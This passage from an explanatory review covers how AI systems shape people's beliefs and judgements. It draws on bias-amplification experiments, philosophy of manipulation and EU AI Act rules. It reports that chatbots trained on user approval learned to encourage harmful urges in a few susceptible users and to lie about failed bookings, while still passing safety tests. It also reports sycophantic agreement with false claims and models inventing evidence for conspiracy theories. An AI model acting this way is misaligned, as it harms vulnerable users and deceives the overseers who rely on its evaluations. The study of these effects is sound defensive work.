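People can also pick up an AI's mistakes when it isn't trying to persuade them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. People answered "more sad" 53% of the time, when the correct figure was 50%. A neural network trained on their answers classified the sets as "more sad" 65% of the time.

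The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. If 53% of the answers are "sad" but they are otherwise random, a program will match the most answers by always answering "sad". When the researchers trained a network on such answers, it answered "sad" every time.

Another 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces, seeing the network's answer after giving their own. They said "more sad" 50% of the time before they saw any of the network's answers, and 61% of the time by the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead didn't become more biased.

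These people answered before they saw the network's answer, so their own judgement had changed. The network had amplified the bias, and people took on most of it without exaggerating it further, since their 61% was still below the network's 65%.

In another task, people estimated the percentage of moving dots that were going to the right. One group of 50 worked with an algorithm whose estimates averaged 25 points too high, and their own estimates became 5 points too high on average. Their bias grew by about a point with each block of trials. A similar group worked with an algorithm that was always correct, and their errors shrank by 3.6 points.

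People didn't notice how much the biased algorithm affected them. In the main version of this task, everyone worked with both algorithms. They said the accurate one had influenced them more, although the two had changed their estimates by similar amounts.

The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, a widely used AI image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed White men. People who looked at these pictures then picked White men as the likeliest financial managers 38% of the time, up from 32% before. The choices of people who looked at abstract patterns instead did not change significantly.

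This is better evidence of learning than the persuasion experiments offer. But in the face and dot tasks the AI kept giving answers throughout, and people made their final choices of financial managers soon after seeing the pictures. Glickman and Sharot say more research is needed on how long the biases last.

### Training on users' approval

Rewarding a chatbot for pleasing people might also train it to mislead them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. In another, users wanted to book a trip but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. After a few rounds of training, the chatbots encouraged the harmful urges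 and told users that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users approved of encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from clues in their background, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Some descriptions suggested that the user was gullible, but the chatbot also learned to target users whose descriptions didn't.

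Some invented numbers show why training favours this. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible. Good advice wins approval from 90% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, while encouragement wins approval from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. Giving everyone good advice gets 88.6% approval overall, and encouraging everyone gets 11.6%. Encouraging only the susceptible users, and giving the rest good advice, gets 90.0%. This is only 1.4 percentage points more than giving everyone good advice, but a program that maximises approval will still do it.

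Average scores can also hide the harm. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original model. This targeting is more worrying than the personalisation Hackenburg and colleagues tested, because it aims harmful advice at the few people who will reward it instead of adjusting arguments for everyone.

All the users were language models, so the study shows what training on approval can produce in a chatbot, but not how many real people would follow the advice or for how long.

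### Chatbots that agree too easily

A chatbot can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a chatbot that hears a person's theory and then offers examples that fit it. A Bayesian learner who treats these examples as ordinary evidence will become too confident in the theory.

Suppose someone is trying to learn which numbers between 1 and 100 belong to a set. They think "even numbers" and "all numbers" are equally likely, and the right answer is "all numbers". A teacher who picked examples at random would soon show them an odd one. A chatbot that had heard them suggest even numbers might show 8, 24 and 62. Each is twice as likely to be picked if the set contains only even numbers, because there are half as many to pick from. The three examples raise the person's confidence in the wrong answer from 50% to 89%, and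 two more would raise it to 97%.

The mistake is to assume that the examples are random. People choosing between the two squares faced the same problem, because the rewards they saw were real but unrepresentative. The paper tests its prediction by having people try to discover a rule about numbers, and compares agreeable chatbots with ones whose feedback can show people they are wrong.

People can also get an AI to agree with a false claim by insisting on it. In *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, Hedrih (2026) reports that seven language models were tested and affirmed a false statement in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their replies when a user kept repeating it. With the worst of these models, a student who kept defending a wrong answer would have a fair chance of being told it was right.

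Flattery may matter more over time if it keeps people coming back. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering chatbots can make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. Flattery also makes people trust the chatbot more and depend on it more. These changes could affect what people learn in later sessions, but no experiment described here followed people through weeks of conversations with a misleading chatbot.

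### Which defences have researchers tested?

The table shows what changed in each of the main experiments, when researchers last measured it, and which defences they tried.

| Study | What changed | Last measurement | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Choices in a task | During the task | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political opinions | After one month | None |
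| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Belief in conspiracy theories, which fell | After two months | None, as the aim was to correct beliefs |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in conspiracy theories, up or down | Same session | Instructions to be truthful, models' own refusals, later correction |
| Glickman and Sharot | People's own judgements | Same session | None directly |
| Williams and colleagues | The chatbot's behaviour | After training | Safety examples and filtering during training |

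Telling a chatbot to be truthful reduces how much it misleads people. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its attempts to promote conspiracy theories raised belief by an average of 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. The instruction hardly changed how much it reduced belief when it argued against the theories. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and belief in those conversations fell by 14 points.

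But when the truthful chatbot did promote a theory, it had 64% of the ordinary version's effect. Only 6% of its claims were clearly false. It misled people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context, which a fact-checker who examined one claim at a time would miss.

Models vary widely in whether they refuse to mislead people. When told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and belief in it fell by 14 points. Under the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false.

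Correcting people afterwards worked very well. In the first experiment, people learned in a second conversation that the chatbot had misled them and why its false claims were wrong. Their belief dropped by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. However, the correction came immediately and combined a warning with detailed rebuttals, so it's unclear whether a later correction or a warning alone would have been enough. The experiment also didn't test whether people would have looked for a second source themselves. Outside an experiment, they would first need some reason to suspect the chatbot.

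Defences during training were less reliable. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but the therapy chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour even when these examples made up to 75% of it. The examples also improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could make a harmful chatbot look safe. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but the booking chatbot switched from lying about failed bookings to talking people out of their trips.

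Glickman and Sharot suggest making people more aware of AI bias, though they didn't test this. They did test the effect of lower trust in the source, by telling people that the network's answers came from another person. These people changed their answers in 17% of disagreements instead of 33%, and in the last block they said "more sad" 55% of the time instead of 61%. Lower trust reduced the network's influence but didn't remove it. A general warning to distrust AI could therefore protect people from a bad AI teacher, but it would probably also reduce what they learn from an accurate one.

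## Where does teaching end and manipulation begin?

No accepted definition of manipulation clearly separates it from teaching. It matters whether the influence is hidden, how it affects the person's reasoning, who chose its aim and whether the person can object. The European Union's AI law bans only manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm, so most of what robots and AI teachers do falls under other rules.

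Three cases count as manipulation under some definitions but not others. The first is the robot arm that exaggerates its lag to speed up learning. The second is a tutor that sets easier problems after a student fails and hides the difficulty level, because students might give up if they saw that it had moved them down. The third is a chatbot that states only facts but picks the ones that favour one side of an argument.

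### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. Persuasion, by contrast, openly offers reasons, and coercion openly removes options.

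The robot arm's influence has to be hidden, because its plan depends on people attributing the whole lag to the arm. The weakness it exploits is less clear. People assume the arm is moving as it normally does, which is usually sensible. The robot is a manipulator under this definition only if that trust counts as a weakness.

The tutor plays on a clearer weakness, the tendency to give up after a setback. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level. They find this plausibly manipulative because it works outside people's awareness and uses a bias in how they choose. They don't object to nutrition labels, which help people think. They also accept that a manipulative strategy can be justified if it does enough good, so calling the tutor manipulative doesn't settle whether it should stop what it's doing.

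Whether the chatbot is manipulating people depends on what they know about it. It persuades them openly if it tells them it will argue for one side, but if it poses as a neutral adviser, it hides its aim even though every fact it gives is true.

This definition seems to miss manipulation that isn't hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Susser and colleagues suspect that most open guilt-tripping and temptation are failed attempts at hidden influence, but the teenager doesn't seem to be trying to hide anything.

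If covertness alone made influence manipulative, a lot of ordinary teaching would also count as manipulation. A teacher may open a lesson with a sum that everyone can do, to build confidence, and explaining this to the class would spoil the effect. Susser and colleagues can excuse this teacher because their definition also requires exploiting a weakness, but the line between covert teaching and manipulation then depends mostly on what "exploit" means.

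Software makes the problem worse. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that many AI systems may already count as covert because few people understand how they work. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation, but one that can backfire in some cases.

### Manipulation as bad reasoning

Other definitions of manipulation depend on how an influence affects a person's reasoning. One counts only influences that bypass reasoning entirely, as a subliminal advert would if it worked. That excludes all three cases, but it also excludes guilt trips, so it is too narrow. A definition that covers every non-rational influence is too broad, because it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

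A more promising idea is that manipulation makes reasoning worse. The philosopher Robert Noggle once described it as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. For example, a belief should be true, and attention should go to what matters for the choice.

On this account, the chatbot looks manipulative because its user focuses too much on one side's facts and becomes more confident than the full evidence would justify. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give a similar example of someone who persuades you not to board a plane by telling you about real crashes. If the chatbot has disclosed its side, the user can allow for the missing facts, though they may not know what those facts are.

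The robot shows people misleading evidence, but if its model of the learner is right, their estimate of the lag becomes accurate sooner. Another philosopher, Massimo Renzo, could still object, because his definition of manipulation includes getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. In the earlier worked example, the learner pushes harder after seeing a lag of 0.30, which the arm never has on its own. The objection weakens once the robot stops exaggerating and the learner is responding to the real lag.

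A tutor can hide the difficulty level of its problems without misleading the student, since not knowing the level is different from having a false belief about it. But a student who solves ten easy problems may wrongly conclude that they are ready for the exam. The tutor could avoid this by honestly telling the student how likely they are to pass, while still hiding the level of each problem.

### Four questions instead of one definition

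Some philosophers doubt that any definition can cover every case. Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature of an influence that seems objectionable and ask whether that feature is a problem. Carroll, Chan and colleagues do something similar for AI systems, using four features:

- **Incentive:** changing the person would increase the system's reward in training.
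- **Intent:** the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

The table applies these features to the three cases.

| | Robot that exaggerates | Tutor that hides levels | Chatbot that selects facts |
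|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, since its reward penalises the person's error | Yes, whether its reward is learning or time spent | Yes, if training rewards changed minds |
| Intent | Arguably, since its training used a learner model | Perhaps only the designer's | Hard to tell from outside |
| Covertness | High during the lesson | High, but easy to remove | Low if it announces its side |
| Harm | Little, if the learner model is right | Some, if students misjudge what they know | Disputed, if the view is political |

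Every useful tutor has such an incentive, so it is more informative to look at what the reward measures. A student might not be able to tell a tutor that hides levels to increase learning from one that hides them to keep students on the app, but the second would have no reason to stop when the student had learned enough.

Covertness is hard to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed an influence, but people may be wrong about how a system works, and the question may prompt them to say yes.

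Carroll, Chan and colleagues still think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that an influence someone knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. This makes consent very important, but it also classes the teenager's nagging as coercion, which seems too strong.

### Why intent is hard to assign to a planner

Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss one definition of intent from work inspired by criminal law. Under it, a system intends a result if it has other options, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

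The robot arm clearly meets two of these conditions, since it could have done nothing and its reward increases when the person's estimate becomes more accurate. But it can only infer that estimate, not observe it. It is also unclear whether the robot foresees anything during a lesson, because the prediction happened in training and its policy now only has to match each situation with an action.

Chatbots are even harder to judge, because one that has learned from people's approval may have no separate learner model where researchers could look up what effect it predicted its words would have. A more practical test is to change how people respond and see whether the chatbot adapts. If users stopped believing its statistics and it switched to personal stories that changed their minds just as much, its influence would look more planned than accidental.

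Teaching and manipulation both involve an intent to change someone's belief, but they differ in the belief they aim to produce. Even clear evidence of planning therefore wouldn't show which one is happening. The robot arm would plan in the same way if its designers replaced the true lag in its reward with a false one.

The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids the question of whether machines have minds by defining manipulation as a kind of carelessness. A manipulator influences people without regard for whether the method shows them good reasons. The definition fits planners well, because a planner disregards anything its reward and constraints leave out. A chatbot rewarded only for changing opinions is careless in this sense. The robot arm does somewhat better, since its reward includes the accuracy of the person's belief, though not their reasons for it.

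A related option is to hold the designer responsible for not taking enough care. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also insist that describing a system as having intent doesn't excuse the people who built it.

### The case for paternalism

The best argument for hiding parts of a lesson is that learners often can't judge what will help them. Practice that goes badly can teach more than practice that goes well, so a student who chose by how practice felt might well pick the less effective kind. Beginners also don't know enough about a subject to judge what is worth learning.

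The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers and makes her better at reflecting on her own choices. If manipulation is wrong only because it reduces autonomy (people's control over their own lives), this teacher seems to have done nothing wrong.

One reply is that the teacher should still have looked for an honest way to persuade her. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that the manipulation counts against it even if the benefits outweigh that wrong. Renzo adds that someone who manipulates you for your own good still imposes a goal on you instead of leaving you free to choose.

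Others think these worries about autonomy are exaggerated. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people able to choose, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all of it. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. In the case of a tutor, researchers could test whether students who never see their difficulty levels become worse at planning their own practice. None of the trials described here measured this.

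If the learner consents to being influenced, much of the objection no longer applies, and the benefits remain. Someone who hires a personal trainer agrees to let the trainer push them without approving every exercise. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a person could similarly ask a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics.

But consent at the start doesn't protect people from a mistaken learner model. If a tutor wrongly classes a student as slow, it may set easy problems for weeks, and the student won't know anything is wrong. Students therefore also need a way to see and contest the tutor's estimate. Their objections would also give the software useful evidence.

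Some students would use that control to avoid hard work. A tutor could let them move up a level whenever they like but ask for a serious attempt before they move down. This rule would still be paternalistic, but the tutor would be open about it.

### Children and the choice of target

Children can't consent in the same way. The European Commission notes in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* that children's stage of development limits their ability to judge the intentions behind an AI's behaviour. Parents and schools can consent on a child's behalf, but they need to know what the machine is meant to achieve.

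Physics determines the robot arm's target. A maths tutor's target usually comes from a curriculum that parents can read and argue about. The chatbot's target is whatever view its operator wants to promote, and a child is unlikely to find out why the operator wants to promote it.

Patricia Greenspan, another philosopher, suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. This explains why the same method can be acceptable in one setting and not in another. Parents who hire an AI maths tutor agree to let it steer their child towards harder problems, but not towards a political party or its maker's other products.

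A company could also switch its tutor's reward from test gains to time spent in the app after parents have agreed to the original target. Nothing on the screen would have to change, so parents would have no real chance to object unless they were told about the change.

### Does disclosure spoil the lesson?

Telling people about a strategy could make it less effective. Suppose the earlier learner, who corrects 20% of each error, hears that the robot exaggerates its lag but not by how much. If they guess that a third of the lag they see is fake, they treat 0.30 as 0.20, and their estimate after two trials is 0.072. It would be 0.108 without the warning and 0.054 if the robot didn't exaggerate. If they correctly guess that half is fake, their estimate is also 0.054, so the exaggeration has no effect.

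That calculation assumes that people can discount what they see. But the automatic part of movement learning continues even when people try to ignore their errors, so disclosure may reduce the robot's influence on learning by less than calculated.

Telling learners that examples were chosen to teach them can even help them learn. Ouyang and Frank noted that hand-picked examples work best when learners know that someone chose them for teaching. A tutor that said "I picked these two because they're easy to confuse" might teach more than one that didn't explain its choice.

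Disclosing a chatbot's manipulation may be meant to reduce its influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports earlier research finding that chatbots with hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful decisions without being told which tactics to use. The paper describes an interface that discloses manipulation to users, and it uses shifts in belief to evaluate whether the interface counters the chatbot's influence.

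Such experiments are useful for defence, but they don't measure how much less effective a good teacher would be if it disclosed its strategy. None of the trials of robot coaches and tutors described here compared learners who knew the strategy with learners who didn't. Researchers could easily add this comparison to the robot-arm experiment by telling one group about the exaggeration beforehand, another afterwards and a third only once the study was over.

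Telling people afterwards may often be the best compromise, because the lesson has already had its effect and they can refuse the next one. This works less well for the chatbot, whose user may already have voted or bought something.

### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act draws the line mainly by harm. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone puts it on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
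2. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission's guidelines from the same month explain how it reads the law but aren't binding.

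The Commission largely avoids the problem of machine intent. It says the ban can apply even if no person meant the system to manipulate anyone, as when the system learned to do so from its training data or from human feedback. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

The Commission's guidelines allow some subliminal and deceptive techniques in teaching. A language course may use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and users freely agree. Physical rehabilitation may also use them, with explicit consent and under medical standards. Security training may send people fake phishing messages without telling them, because the deception is temporary, educational and not significantly harmful.

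The robot arm and the tutor would therefore almost certainly be legal under this article. The chatbot probably would be too, unless its view led people into, for example, ruinous investments. EU consumer law recognises that accurate information can mislead, but a small shift in political opinion would be hard to count as significant harm.

The Commission's approach is very different from the hidden-influence account. In one of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot is allowed to use subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Susser and colleagues would probably call this manipulation, though they might still think it justified.

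Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's examples include a game that uses unpredictable rewards to make children play compulsively. It distinguishes such games from ordinary software that helps children learn.

### Reading students' emotions

The Act is much stricter about AI systems that infer emotions. Article 5(1)(f) bans them in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, and doesn't require proof of harm. The Commission justifies the ban partly by the imbalance of power between students and institutions, and partly by doubts about whether the technology works.

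The ban covers only inferences from *biometric data*, meaning measurements of someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm. A school can't use a camera to estimate whether students are interested in a lesson, but it can use eye-tracking to catch cheating in an online exam if the software doesn't infer emotions.

These limits leave large gaps for tutoring software. The law allows a tutor to infer that a student is frustrated from the words they type, but not from how they hit the keys. A language app that reads emotions from faces is legal for someone studying alone, but not if their school requires them to use it. So a hidden model of a student's moods could be legal or illegal depending on its inputs, even if the tutor used it in the same way.

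### Duties that haven't started yet

Many AI tutors in schools will face a third set of rules, for *high-risk* systems. Annex III of the Act lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning, which seems to describe most tutors that adapt to the student. The Act permits these systems but requires their providers to manage risks and allow for human oversight.

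These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*) moved the start for stand-alone systems, including those in education, to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

Even then, not every AI system in education will count as high-risk, as Lewis Silkin points out in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A general chatbot that a student uses at home may well not count, even though some of the clearest learning losses in the trials described earlier occurred with ordinary chatbots.

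### Chatbot laws and company rules

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and to remind them at least every three hours to take a break. These measures may help a child who has become attached to a chatbot, but they do nothing to stop a child from having one do their homework in ten minutes.

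Developers can set stricter rules for their own models. Anthropic instructs its Claude models, in a constitution published in January 2026, not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. As a rule of thumb, it adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

That test handles the three cases fairly well. A robot could comfortably explain its exaggeration after the lesson, and a tutor could explain why it hid the levels, but a chatbot that posed as neutral would have to admit that it wasn't. However, a company's rule covers only its own models, and training a model on a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

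### Slow influence

All these rules work best when someone can point to a particular harmful act. The Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up over time, and lists poor school results among the possible effects of addictive games. But the manipulation ban requires a manipulative or deceptive technique and a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made. A student who gets correct answers from a chatbot every evening for two years may learn much less, even though nobody deceived them and no single evening did much damage.

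Small changes in belief are also hard to detect. Suppose a chatbot moves its users' opinions by 0.1 points out of 100 each day, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. By a standard rule of thumb, an auditor who tested the effect of a single day's use would need about 160,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. If the daily shifts add up, they reach 10 points after 100 days, and an auditor who followed people for that long would need only about 16 in each group.

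The shifts might not accumulate, since more than half the effect of a single political conversation faded within a month. To find out, auditors would have to track users over time and compare them with people who didn't use the chatbot. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that outside researchers can rarely get the access they need to study recommender systems, and that companies have little reason to publish evidence that their own products manipulate people.
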